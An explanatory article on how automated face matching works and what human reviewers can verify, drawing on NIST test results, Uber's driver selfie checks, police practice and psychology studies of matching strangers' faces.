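# Human review of face matches: what a reviewer can and cannot verify from a live frame and an enrolment photo

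## How a face match is made and where the human reviewer comes in

Face matching means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Banks, border agencies and employers use it to check identity. They keep a photo of each person from when they signed up (the enrolment photo) and later compare it with an image a camera takes on the spot (the live frame). Software usually does the comparing, and a human reviewer looks at some of the results, or occasionally all of them.

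Uber runs such a check to catch drivers who rent out or lend their accounts, as described in its *Strengthening our processes to verify driver and courier identity in the US* (2025). At varying times, such as when a driver goes online, the app asks for a selfie, and Uber compares it with a profile photo it has already checked against an ID. If the images do not match, Uber temporarily blocks the account, and it may deactivate the account after trained agents review the case. Uber also promises that this review comes before it takes any action on an account, which appears to conflict with the temporary block unless a block does not count as an action.

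MIT Technology Review reported that a driver named Taqi lost access to his Uber account for 48 hours and then, after a selfie a few days later, for a week. He suspected the cause was his slightly longer hair and a few days' stubble. Uber told the magazine that it doesn't deactivate anyone on facial recognition alone and that at least two people check each non-match the software flags. So, by Uber's account, the software scored Taqi's selfie too low for a match, and human reviewers then looked at the same selfie and enrolment photo.

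### From two photographs to a verdict

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software works in an airport e-gate, where a scanner reads the passport photo and a camera photographs the traveller. The software first finds a face in each image. A neural network then turns each face into a vector, a long list of numbers. The network learned in training to give photos of the same person vectors that point in nearly the same direction. No single number represents a feature such as nose width or eye colour, so a reviewer would learn nothing from reading the vector.

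Next the software compares the two vectors, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real vectors contain many more numbers, but two each are enough to show the calculation. If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. If b is instead (4, −3), the vectors are at right angles, the numerator is 12 − 12 = 0, and the similarity is 0.

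Finally, the software declares a match if the score is above a set threshold. In the system that Mueller and colleagues used, scores ran from −0.1 to 1 and the threshold was 0.3. Because that looks oddly low to a layperson, the researchers rescaled the scores to put the threshold at 0.5, which turned a raw score of 0.65 into 0.75 for the same pair of faces. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides from NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition software, explains that developers choose their own ranges (0 to 1, 0 to 100, even 300 to 10,000). It adds that no similarity score is a probability that two photos show the same person, so a reviewer who takes 0.75 to mean a 75% chance is mistaken.

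Setting the threshold means choosing between two kinds of error. Suppose the software gives ten pairs of images these invented scores. Five are match pairs, with two images of the same person, and they score 0.81, 0.67, 0.55, 0.42 and 0.34. The other five are mismatch pairs, with images of two different people, and they score 0.46, 0.31, 0.19, 0.08 and 0.02.

| Threshold | False rejections (of 5 match pairs) | False acceptances (of 5 mismatch pairs) |
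|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 2 (scores 0.46 and 0.31) |
| 0.40 | 1 (score 0.34) | 1 (score 0.46) |
| 0.50 | 2 (scores 0.42 and 0.34) | 0 |

No threshold classifies all ten pairs correctly, because one pair of strangers scores higher than two of the matching pairs. A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users like Taqi. NIST notes that, in database searches, operators may set the threshold to meet a security target or to limit how many candidates go to human reviewers. In the latter case, how strict the software is depends partly on the size of the review team.

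NIST calls the two error rates the false match rate and the false non-match rate. The international standard behind these terms uses "false accept" and "false reject" only for whole transactions, in which a person may get several attempts. The distinction matters when a driver can retake the selfie, because each retry gives both the right person and an impostor another chance to pass.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false rejections depend strongly on photo quality, while false acceptances come mainly from real physical resemblance between people and occur even when both images are pristine. A better camera will therefore reduce false rejections much more than false acceptances.

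### Verification and identification

Uber's selfie check is an example of verification, a one-to-one comparison to check whether a person is who they claim to be. In identification, the software compares one image with every face in a database and returns the closest candidates, as when police search a collection of photos using a picture from a crime scene.

Searching is harder. When the person is not in the database, the software has to give a low score to every single face in it. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, a search through N faces produces at least one false match with probability

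1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

For a database of one million faces, that comes to about 63%. The formula is only a rough guide because, as NIST warns, some search algorithms do not simply run a series of one-to-one comparisons.

The reviewer's job differs as well. In police investigations, the software often ranks candidates without applying a threshold, and people judge the most similar ones. For aircraft boarding, operators want a high threshold so that staff seldom have to step in. An investigator's shortlist contains the faces most similar to the wanted one out of perhaps hundreds of thousands, so even a wrong candidate may look convincing. An impostor on a driver's account hasn't been selected for resemblance in this way, unless they chose the account because they look like its owner.

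A system usually applies one fixed threshold to everybody, and error rates can then differ greatly between groups. In one example on NIST's slides, the false positive rate in searches for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for European women. Part of the gap reflects the test database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so searches for East Asian women had more chances of a false match. But a threefold difference in numbers hardly explains a factor of 200. The other influence NIST names is how well the algorithm tells apart two people from the same group.

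### How accurate the software is now

NIST's ongoing test is the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), one of two programmes into which NIST split its older Face Recognition Vendor Test. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* gives the results as of October 19, 2026, for 451 developers. These figures are second-hand, and Neurotechnology has an interest in them because it is one of the highly ranked developers. NIST fixes the share of mismatch pairs that each algorithm wrongly accepts, then counts the match pairs that the algorithm wrongly rejects.

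| Images compared | Mismatch pairs accepted | Match pairs rejected: best algorithm | Match pairs rejected: median developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa portrait with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo with unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

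When the portrait on file is good and an officer supervises the webcam photo, the leading algorithm rejects about one genuine traveller in 700. At the kiosk, where nobody supervises the photo, many faces tilt downwards and some are partly out of the frame. The leading algorithm there rejects one genuine user in 30 and the median algorithm about one in eight, even though the kiosk test allows ten times as many false acceptances as the border tests.

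The kiosk row is probably the closer guide to a driver's selfie, though none of the rows matches it exactly. Drivers cooperate, as travellers do, but they take the picture alone, and MIT Technology Review heard from drivers with scratched cameras and cheap phones.

There is less public data on properly uncontrolled images. Until 2023 the test included "wild" photos, press-style pictures of people who made no effort to face the camera. In March of that year the best algorithm wrongly rejected 2.93% of match pairs, with false acceptances at 1 in 100,000. None of the six scenarios that NIST reports today includes such photos. ROC (2024), a developer of face recognition software, called in a slide presentation for a test set that would include them, and argued that errors on such images were almost certainly still falling exponentially. If ROC is right, the 2023 figure is out of date. On good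 portraits, by contrast, the best algorithms have nearly stopped improving. The best result for visa portraits against border photos was 0.16% in March 2023 and is 0.14% now.

Buyers do not always get the leading algorithm, so their error rates may be higher than the low numbers above. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported that an algorithm from Entrust, which sells identity checks, ranked 178th on visa and border photos in January 2026, after climbing more than 100 places. On pairs of border photos, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported a false rejection rate of 1.08% for the 112th-placed algorithm, roughly four times the best rate in the table.

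The other caution is that the one-in-a-million false acceptance rate in the visa and border test is for pairs of strangers of the same sex, who may differ in age and country of origin. Telling an account holder from his brother is much harder.

### Where the reviewer comes in

If 100,000 drivers each take a selfie and all are the rightful account holders, the software wrongly rejects 140 of them at the best rate in the table and 13,170 at the worst. Somebody has to deal with those people. Database searches also had an older reason for human review. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the scores were so weak that true and false matches became indistinguishable, and concluded that a person had to decide. Algorithms have improved since, but weak scores still occur.

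Operators arrange human review in different ways, and the arrangement determines which errors a person can correct. In some systems, people review every result. Uber, for example, has let its UK drivers choose whether software or human reviewers verify their selfies, and the reviewers do the whole comparison for drivers who choose them. In other systems of this kind, the reviewer checks the software's result. Reviewing every result is the only arrangement that routinely shows a reviewer false acceptances with high scores, but it is also the most expensive, and nearly every pair the reviewer sees will be fine.

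Referring only the borderline results reduces the reviewers' workload. The operator sets two thresholds, and the software accepts everything above the upper one, rejects everything below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. With the invented scores from earlier and a band from 0.30 to 0.50, the software decides six of the ten pairs, all correctly, and refers the pairs at 0.46, 0.42, 0.34 and 0.31. The highest and lowest of those four are mismatch pairs and the middle two are match pairs, so the score does not help the reviewer tell them apart.

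Uber described a one-sided version of this to MIT Technology Review, in which only scores below the threshold are referred to human reviewers. Two people look at every flagged non-match. An impostor who looks enough like the account holder to pass never reaches them by this route.

Other reviews begin only when a rejected person complains. Biometric Update's *Uber faces more challenges over its face biometric driver ID system* reported Uber's statement that disputed decisions often go to a panel of three people, and to a second panel if the first cannot agree. Drivers in the US can also ask for a review of a deactivation and supply further information, so the reviewer has more evidence than two pictures. These reviews do not catch people the software accepted by mistake, because those people do not complain. The nearest equivalent is a report from a passenger that the driver does not look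 like the profile photo in the app, after which Uber makes the driver verify again.

### How to measure a reviewer

People are surprisingly poor at matching the faces of strangers, and the percentage of correct answers is a bad measure of how poor. Researchers prefer two numbers from signal detection theory, a statistical treatment of yes-or-no judgements. Sensitivity, written d', expresses how well a viewer tells match pairs from mismatch pairs. Response bias, written c, expresses how far the viewer leans towards one answer. If H is the share of match pairs that the viewer accepts, and F the share of mismatch pairs that the viewer accepts, then

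d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A d' of zero means that the viewer accepts pairs of different people as often as genuine pairs, and so cannot tell them apart. A negative c means that the viewer leans towards answering "same person", and a positive c means that they lean towards "different people".

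In an invented example, a reviewer named Anna accepts 90% of match pairs and 10% of mismatch pairs, which gives her a d' of 2.56 and a c of 0. Another reviewer, Ben, accepts 98% of match pairs and 30% of mismatch pairs, for a d' of 2.58 and a c of −0.76. They are about equally good at telling faces apart, but Ben accepts pairs more readily and lets through three times as many impostors. If one pair in ten is a mismatch, Anna gets 90% of the answers right and Ben gets 95%, so a ranking by percentage correct would favour Ben. Approving every pair without looking would score 90%, the same as Anna.

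The reviewer also has a threshold. Mueller and colleagues asked participants to rate each pair from 1, "definitely different", to 6, "definitely same", and counted 4 or more as a match. If the cutoff had been 5, fewer match pairs and fewer mismatch pairs would have been counted as matches. The participants' c, which measures their bias against calling a match, would have risen, while their d', which measures how well they tell matches from mismatches, would have stayed roughly the same. Similarly, a manager who tells a review team to be stricter could raise its threshold without making anyone better at comparing faces.

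Both formulas also require the true answer for every pair, which is known in an experiment but mostly unknown to a company running live checks. Rejected people complain, so the company can make some estimate of H. It has much less evidence for F, because an impostor whom the reviewer approves is recorded as a successful check. To measure F properly, the company would have to add pairs it knows are mismatched to the reviewer's queue.

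## Four views of what human review is worth

A driver whose selfie goes to Uber's human reviewers can't tell how often the reviewers are right, or whether they look at anything besides the two photographs. Legislators, police forces, psychologists and civil-liberties groups disagree about how much such a check is worth. Some see the reviewer as the safeguard, and others as the least reliable part of the process. A third group thinks review works if the right people follow the right procedure, and a fourth thinks no comparison of two images should settle a serious matter by itself. Quite a few people hold more than one of these views.

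### The reviewer as the safeguard

*The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (Baker, 2022) makes the most confident case for human review. Stewart Baker, a former policy chief at the US Department of Homeland Security, was answering the charge that face recognition makes more errors with women and minorities. He thought it "stunningly easy" to prevent most of the resulting harm by having police require the investigating officer to check each match with "his or her own judgment, and eyesight".

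Baker argued that identity checks already work this way. When airport software reports a mismatch, someone compares the traveller's face with the photo and asks a few questions rather than turning the traveller away. Baker considers this a minor inconvenience. That seems fair for a traveller who loses five minutes, but less so for a driver like Taqi, who lost a week's work. The airport officer can also question the traveller in person, whereas someone reviewing selfies may have only two images.

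British police forces make a similar promise. British Transport Police (2026), which polices the railways, began piloting live facial recognition in February 2026, using cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist. Its policy states that there "will always be a human being making the decision" to approach someone. The government told the UK Parliament that the officer first decides whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to engage with the person, and only then what action to take, if any. For searches of stored custody photos, the government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* describes two checks. A specially trained operator looks at the results, and an investigating officer reviews whatever the operator confirms.

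European legislators also wanted two reviewers. *Recital 73* of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, cites the "significant consequences for persons" of a wrong match. It states that nobody should act on certain database identifications until at least two people have separately confirmed them. The system could log each confirmation automatically, which would leave a record that people did check. The rule does not cover a driver's selfie, because the Act excludes one-to-one verification from this kind of identification.

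There is also a technical argument for human review. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, are sceptical of human oversight but acknowledge that even highly accurate software can make errors that are "obvious to a human observer". A person may also know something the software doesn't, such as that the account holder has a brother who drives the same car.

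Other defenders of review care more about responsibility than accuracy. After the courier Pa Manjang lost access to his Uber Eats account, the company said its human review ensured it was not "making decisions about someone's livelihood in a vacuum, without oversight", according to a press article in the AI Incident Database. A courier can explain himself to a person and ask for reasons. This argument holds even if the reviewer compares faces no better than the software, as long as the reviewer has the authority to restore the account.

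The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners in England and Wales, responded to an evaluation showing that the face search tool in the Police National Database was, in some circumstances, more likely to match black and Asian people incorrectly. The commissioners acknowledged that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but said this was "more by luck than design" and that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

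### The reviewer as the weak link

Carragher and Hancock call the human operator "a limiting factor". In their experiments, people who saw the decisions of accurate software did better than people working alone, but worse than the software alone. Participants failed to correct some of the software's errors and overturned many of its correct decisions.

The harm from overturning correct decisions is easy to underestimate. Suppose software judges 1,000 pairs of faces and gets 990 right, and a reviewer then checks them all. If the reviewer corrects five of the ten errors but overturns 2% of the correct decisions, or about 20 pairs, the number of errors rises from 10 to about 25.

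More generally, let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × o

If the software errs once in 100 pairs and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer overturns fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions. If the software errs once in 1,000 pairs, that limit falls to about one in 2,000, so better software is harder for the same reviewer to improve on.

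This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. A company might accept a few more impostors to lock out fewer genuine drivers. The result also depends on which pairs the reviewer sees. If nearly all drivers are honest, most of the non-matches that the software flags will be mistakes, so a reviewer who sees only those can correct many errors with little risk of overturning a correct decision.

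Carragher and Hancock have several reasons to expect reviewers to correct the software poorly. Matching strangers' faces is hard, and the pairs that are difficult for the software tend to be difficult for people too. People are also only moderately good at judging their own ability. A reviewer who disagrees with the software therefore has little basis for deciding which of them is more likely to be right.

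The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* quotes Baker's argument, attributing it to "one commentator", and replies that such confidence in human oversight "may be misplaced". People are better at recognising faces of their own race than those of others, so an officer who checks the software's matches by eye could repeat the bias that Baker wanted the check to remove.

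The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), a Cambridge study of British police deployments of face recognition, also found that the deployments did not ensure "a reliable 'human in the loop'". This criticises how the police organised the work but leaves open whether they could have organised it better.

Carragher and Hancock want people to keep some means of flagging the software's worst errors, and don't propose removing the operator either. They concede that their participants, members of the public recruited online for a small payment, may have taken the task less seriously than a border officer would. But they doubt that this difference would make human review effective, since many professionals have only average ability at matching faces.

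### Better reviewers, working independently

The psychologists David White, Mike Burton and Rob Jenkins were also unimpressed with the average reviewer. They tested Australian passport officers and found them no more accurate than students, according to the University of York's *Passport study reveals vulnerability in photo-ID security checks* (2014). But some people are much better at the task than others, so Burton wanted agencies to "recruit people who are innately better at this process". He suspected that a focus on training "may be ploughing efforts in the wrong direction". The Australian Passport Office took the advice and began testing recruits on face matching.

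Jonathon Phillips of NIST and his colleagues have more faith in professional expertise. The University of Maryland's *UMD Study Validates Face Recognition Experts* describes their 2018 study, in which forensic facial examiners, who compare faces for criminal investigations, were much more accurate than untrained people. Combining several examiners' judgements improved accuracy further, and pairing one examiner with leading software produced the best results. Rama Chellappa, a co-author whose group built some of that software, saw in this "the possibility that humans can trust machines to help them".

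Burton and Phillips seem to disagree about training, but both could be right. Forensic laboratories may attract people who are already good with faces, or examiners' training may improve face matching in a way that passport officers' training doesn't. Comparing examiners with untrained people can't by itself distinguish between these explanations.

The software's verdict may sway even talented reviewers. Carragher and Hancock suggest that reviewers judge the pair without knowing the verdict, and that a formula then combines the two judgements in a weighted average, which researchers call fusion. Suppose the reviewer and the software each rate a pair from 0 (different people) to 1 (same person), and anything above 0.5 counts as a match. The reviewer gives 0.2 and the software gives 0.7. With equal weights, the average is 0.45, so the pair is not a match. If the software has the better record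 and gets 80% of the weight, the average is 0.60 and the pair is a match.

Choosing those weights requires a record of how often each side was right, and a company running live checks mostly lacks one, especially for impostors. Independence is also hard to arrange, because a reviewer whose queue contains only flagged non-matches knows what the software decided, even if the screen hides the score. The EU recital calls for two people to confirm an identification separately, but not for them to decide before they learn the system's result.

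### More evidence than two images

The strongest argument for wanting more than a face comparison is a case in which the comparison was correct. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a sex offender in Florida who used a dating app to message an undercover officer he took for a 13-year-old girl. He sent two photos copied from a stranger's Facebook page. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the photos through a face database, found the man they showed and arrested him. The software had identified the right face, and even the best forensic examiner would have agreed with the match, but the man had not sent the photos.

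The database belongs to the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. In another case, when a man sued over his arrest by Jacksonville Beach police, the office replied that face recognition results "are never 'matches'" and that "Independent investigation is required". It blamed "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. As a defendant, the office had reason to blame the arresting officer, but its rule is common. At the FBI, trained examiners evaluate every face search and investigators must corroborate the leads, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The New York police treat a possible match as "an investigative lead only", which is not enough to justify an arrest.

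HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, takes the same position. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a potential match through further enquiries. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that officers were treating results as "bona fide evidence rather than a probability score". A similarity score isn't a probability, but the objection doesn't depend on that wording.

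*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, offers a useful test of corroboration, which is to ask what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the offence without the algorithm's suggestion. A witness who then picks the suspect out of a set of photos adds less than it might seem, because the software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the person on camera and an honest witness could easily make the same mistake.

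The US watchdog group POGO is doubtful about using face matches even as leads. Its *Key facts about face recognition for policymaking* warns that overconfidence in a match can encourage "confirmation bias and sloppy follow-up". Once investigators have a name, they may look for facts that fit it and neglect the rest.

These sources all concern police work, but the principle also applies to identity checks. Uber already looks for other signs of account sharing, such as several devices linked to one account, and says these signs can trigger more frequent selfie checks. A reviewer could also use them as evidence when deciding whether a doubtful selfie shows the account holder.

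### Where the views fit together and where they part

Much of what these four views recommend is compatible. Kathryn Stone, the HMICFRS inspector who spoke about its report, wants decisions to remain "subject to human judgment", and HMICFRS also insists in the report on further enquiries. Baker's airport officer asks questions, which is a way of gathering more evidence. Under the EU recital, overseers should have "the necessary competence, training and authority". Burton complained that "one photograph does not give us a true representation" of a person, and was studying whether passports should carry several. A careful operator could test reviewers before hiring them, withhold the software's verdict from them and let them ask for further evidence.

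The sharpest conflict concerns operators who do none of this and put an untested person in front of the machine's verdict. Baker thinks that even this would remove most of the harm. Carragher and Hancock's findings suggest that it could make the results worse than the software's own. Who is right depends on the answers to several questions:

- How accurately can a person compare two strangers' photographs without help? Baker needs ordinary officers to be good at it. Burton's proposal works even if most people are bad at it, as long as employers can find the exceptions.
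- How much do poor lighting, low resolution and old photographs take away? If a blurred image no longer contains the details that distinguish two people, a gifted reviewer can't recover them and should decline to decide.
- What do two images leave out even when they are perfect? The Jacksonville arrest shows that a correct match can support a false conclusion. If such cases are common, even the best reviewers will need other evidence.
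- Which cases does the reviewer see? As at Uber, reviewers don't see high-scoring impostors in the "lights out" systems that Noyes and Moreton describe in *Written evidence (NTL0026)*.
- Can reviewers form an opinion of their own once they know what the software decided? If they can't, a second or third reviewer who sees the same verdict may add very little.
- Can better reviewers or better procedures cure the faults? Burton would change the hiring and Phillips's results favour combining judgements, while POGO's warning applies to any procedure that begins by giving investigators a name.

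## How accurately people match photographs of strangers

A reviewer who compares a driver's selfie with an enrolment photo has normally never met the driver, and people often make mistakes when they match photographs of strangers. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, and in most of their experiments the average viewer got between one answer in ten and one in three wrong. The pictures were usually clear and recent, so these figures are closer to a best case than to ordinary work. Stewart Baker trusts an officer's eyesight to catch bad matches, and many people would probably agree with him because they recognise friends and relatives easily.

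### Friends and strangers

In *Variability in photos of the same face* (2011), Jenkins, White and colleagues gave 20 British students 40 shuffled photos and asked them to group the photos by person, without telling them how many people there were. The photos showed two Dutch celebrities the students didn't know, with 20 photos of each. All came from the internet and showed the face roughly from the front. No student correctly found two people. The median answer was 7.5, and answers ranged from 3 to 16.

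Twenty Dutch volunteers who knew both women sorted the same deck, almost all of them perfectly. So the photos contained enough information to tell who was who, but only for viewers who already knew the faces.

The British students rarely put the two women in one pile, making fewer than one such mistake each on average. They more often failed to see that two quite different-looking photos showed the same woman. Andrews and Burton (2013) repeated the task in *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations*, and viewers who had no hint of the right number again sorted the photos into about 7.5 identities. Viewers who know in advance that there are only two people sort almost perfectly, according to Bindemann and Hole (2020), in *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance*. The pictures are the same, but viewers learn from the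 hint that one face can vary far more than they had assumed.

We have seen our friends tired, laughing, sunburnt and badly lit, so we know roughly how much their appearance varies. With a stranger we have only the two pictures, and we must guess whether a difference between them comes from the face, the light or the camera. Familiarity even makes up for bad images. In an experiment described in *More than a sum of parts* (2018), people matched photos to poor CCTV pictures. Those who personally knew the people shown were right about 90% of the time, and strangers did significantly worse with the same pictures.

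People match strangers' faces mostly by how alike the photos look. In *Understanding face matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2022), 71 students judged 60 pairs of faces and then rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7. The more alike two photos of the same person looked, the more often students judged them correctly (the correlations were 0.73 and 0.88 in two sets of pairs). When the photos showed different people, greater similarity went with lower accuracy (−0.79). This explains many mistakes, because similarity is only indirect evidence of identity. Two photos of the same man can look less alike because of a few days' stubble, and his brother's photo can look much like his own.

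A reviewer could try to learn a face by looking at more photos of it. Bindemann and Hole describe an experiment in which people had to find a target among 30 faces. They succeeded about 50% of the time with one photo of the target and about 90% with six. The benefit did not carry over to other faces, so a reviewer who has studied thousands of drivers is still unfamiliar with the next one. For side-by-side pairs, *Search efforts and face recognition* (2024) lists more mixed results. In some experiments extra photos helped viewers accept more match pairs without accepting more mismatch pairs, in others viewers accepted more of both, and in a few the photos made no difference. A company that keeps a driver's past selfies could easily show the reviewer several of them, but it would have to test whether this helped.

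### Cashiers, face arrays and the Glasgow test

Richard Kemp and his colleagues used a London supermarket to test whether photographs on credit cards would stop fraud. The Independent's *Photo-cards lose credit* reported that 44 students each shopped with four cards. One card showed the student as they looked that day, and another showed the student with cosmetic changes. The other two were fraudulent, one showing someone who resembled the student and the other someone who didn't.

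The six cashiers knew to look out for fraudulent cards. They still accepted 64% of the cards with a lookalike's photo and 35% of those with a different-looking person's photo, and they rejected 14% of the valid cards. Megreya and Burton (2008), in *Matching Faces to Photographs*, give the 35% figure as 34% and say that even the different-looking people matched the shopper in age, sex and race.

Six cashiers is a small sample, and the photos measured only two centimetres by two. But the photos were just a few days old, and the cashiers had been warned that impostors would be in the queue, which doesn't normally happen. Kemp thought detection would be even lower outside an experiment.

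In 1999, Bruce and colleagues reported a laboratory test that, unlike the 1997 shop study by Kemp's team, did not use tiny photos. As Megreya and Burton describe it, viewers saw a target face and an array of ten others and had to pick out the target, who was missing from half of the arrays. All the photos were taken on the same day, but with different cameras. Viewers were wrong about 30% of the time, whether or not the target was present. An array of ten faces is closer to the shortlist an investigator gets from a database search than to a selfie check, and the result suggests that investigators can't be relied on to notice when none of the candidates is right.

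Bruce's team also found that viewers relied more on the hair and head outline than on the eyes, nose and mouth. Accuracy fell by 35% when the team removed the hair and head outline from one of the images, according to Fysh (2017), in *Time Pressure and Human-Computer Interaction in Face Matching*. Removing the eyes, nose and mouth reduced it by only 11%. This is a problem for identity checks, because hair is the easiest part of the head to change. Taqi, the Uber driver with the slightly longer hair, could have had the same trouble with a human reviewer as he suspected he had with the software.

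People differ in how much they rely on hair when matching faces. Fysh reports that Egyptian adults, who live where headscarves often cover the hair, were better than British adults at matching faces from the inner features alone, and the British did better with the outer features.

Most later studies use pairs of faces, and the usual benchmark is the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which Burton, White and McNeill published in 2010. Its short version has 40 pairs, half of which show the same person. The two photos of the same person were taken a few minutes apart with different cameras, so neither ageing nor a new haircut can explain an error. The average score is 81.3%, and individual scores range from 50%, which is what guessing would give, to 100%.

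### The Sydney passport officers

Students and cashiers aren't specialists, so White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, studied officers at the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day. The officers checked faces for a living and had more than eight years' experience on average. Nearly all had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature. The study led Burton to recommend hiring people with a natural talent for matching faces.

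Thirty officers sat at their desks while 34 students, playing passport applicants, went from desk to desk with numbered cards. The officer typed the card's number into a laptop, and a photo appeared for ten seconds. It showed either the student at the desk or the other student who looked most similar. Officers had to decide in that time whether the photo was valid. The students couldn't see the screen and didn't know whether their card was genuine or fraudulent, so nervousness could not give them away. Each officer judged about 13 valid and 13 fraudulent photos.

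The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photos and wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. They therefore accepted 94% of the match pairs (H) and 14% of the mismatch pairs (F). With z(0.94) = 1.555 and z(0.14) = −1.080, that gives

d' = 1.555 − (−1.080) = 2.635, or about 2.6

c = −½[1.555 + (−1.080)] = −0.2375, or about −0.24

The officers had a d' of 2.6, about the same as the invented reviewers Anna and Ben, and a negative c, which means they leaned towards accepting. With the same d' and no lean, they would have wrongly accepted about 9% of impostors and wrongly rejected about 9% of genuine matches, so they accepted some of the impostors because of where they set their threshold.

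The 14% error rate also understates how often people would make this mistake in practice. The photos were only a few days old, and the researchers chose each impostor from a varied group of just 17 students of the same sex. Someone who buys or borrows a passport can look for a much closer resemblance or change their appearance to match the photo.

A week later, thirty officers took the short Glasgow test, viewing each pair on a large screen for six seconds. They scored 79.2% on average, against the norm of 81.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. White and colleagues found no effect of experience in either test. Longer-serving officers did slightly worse with the live applicants, but that analysis included only 27 officers, so the result could easily be noise. Years of service also made no difference in another test, which used older photographs.

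### Whether it helps to see the person

Megreya and Burton found no sign that people match a face to a photograph more accurately when they see the person in front of them, as a border officer does, than when they see an image, as somebody reviewing selfies does. They showed 100 Egyptian students 36 young men, one at a time, each alongside a good photograph no more than eight months old. Half the students saw the men in person and the other half saw them in a still taken from a video. The students had no time limit.

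Students who saw the men in person were right 83% of the time, and those who saw the stills were right 84% of the time. But the students who saw a live person accepted more of both the valid photos and the wrong ones. The table compares their results with those of the cashiers and passport officers. The d' and c values are calculated from each group's average rates, so they may differ slightly from an average of individual scores.

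| Who compared what | Match pairs accepted | Mismatch pairs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers: live shopper with lookalike's card | 86% | 64% | 0.7 | −0.72 |
| Cashiers: live shopper with different-looking person's card | 86% | 35% | 1.5 | −0.35 |
| Sydney officers: live applicant with photo | 94% | 14% | 2.6 | −0.24 |
| Egyptian students: live person with photo | 89% | 23% | 2.0 | −0.26 |
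| Egyptian students: two images | 85% | 16% | 2.0 | −0.01 |

In every test with a live person, the viewers leaned towards accepting. Embarrassment about calling someone an impostor to his face can't explain much of this, because the Egyptian men stood silently and the students only wrote down their answers. A reviewer at a screen loses little accuracy by not meeting the driver, and may be slightly more willing to reject a match. A border officer still has the advantage of being able to ask questions, which the researchers deliberately ruled out in these tests.

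In one experiment covered in Fysh's review, by Bruce and colleagues, accuracy rose from 68% with still pictures to 79% when viewers compared a photo with video. A later study did not find this advantage in students. Together, these results are weak support for asking every driver to record a video to help the reviewer, though a video may be useful for other purposes.

The tendency to accept seems to contradict the sorting experiment, where British students often mistook photos of one woman for photos of several. The photos probably explain the difference. Jenkins and colleagues used 20 pictures of each woman, with varied lighting and expressions, whereas the Sydney applicants looked much as they had a few days earlier. Viewers tend to reject true matches when photos of the same person differ a lot. With recent, standardised photos, the remaining risk is that they accept a lookalike. Comparing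 a selfie from a cheap phone with an old profile photo is closer to the first situation, so human reviewers may also wrongly reject honest drivers.

### Whether practice helps

The Sydney study had too few officers to rule out a modest benefit from experience. In *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, Papesh (2018) tested 848 American notaries, who must check identity before they witness a signature, along with 67 bank employees and 35 students. Everyone judged 30 pairs of faces online, half of which showed the same person. One face in each pair was set into a mock driving licence. When the pair showed the same person, the two photos were taken about a year and a half apart.

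The students had an average d' of 1.87, the bank employees 1.77 and the notaries 1.70, but these differences were not reliable. Neither years in the job nor the number of identity checks per week predicted accuracy. Because age could have hidden a benefit of practice, Papesh also compared professionals aged 30 to 50. Those who checked more than ten IDs a week did no better than those who checked none.

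Accuracy fell slightly with age. The correlations were about −0.13 for match pairs and −0.12 for mismatch pairs, so age accounted for less than 2% of the variation in accuracy between people. Papesh calls the effect strong, which is true of the statistical evidence that it exists but not of its size. An employer who hired reviewers by age would gain very little accuracy.

The notaries volunteered without pay and risked nothing by getting a pair wrong, so they may have taken less care than they do at work. But care at work isn't always enough. Papesh recounts how a group of con artists befriended and murdered Clifford Lambert, a 75-year-old art dealer in California, in 2008. One of them posed as Lambert before a notary, who accepted his ID and witnessed a document that gave the group access to about $200,000. The notary had also taken the man's fingerprint, which eventually led to the conviction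 of six people, but too late to stop the theft.

Some groups of professionals do match faces better than novices. Wirth and Carbon (2017) found this for German passport officers, and forensic examiners also have a clear advantage. The German result may reflect who becomes an officer or how they train as much as their experience on the job, and comparing officers with novices can't separate these factors.

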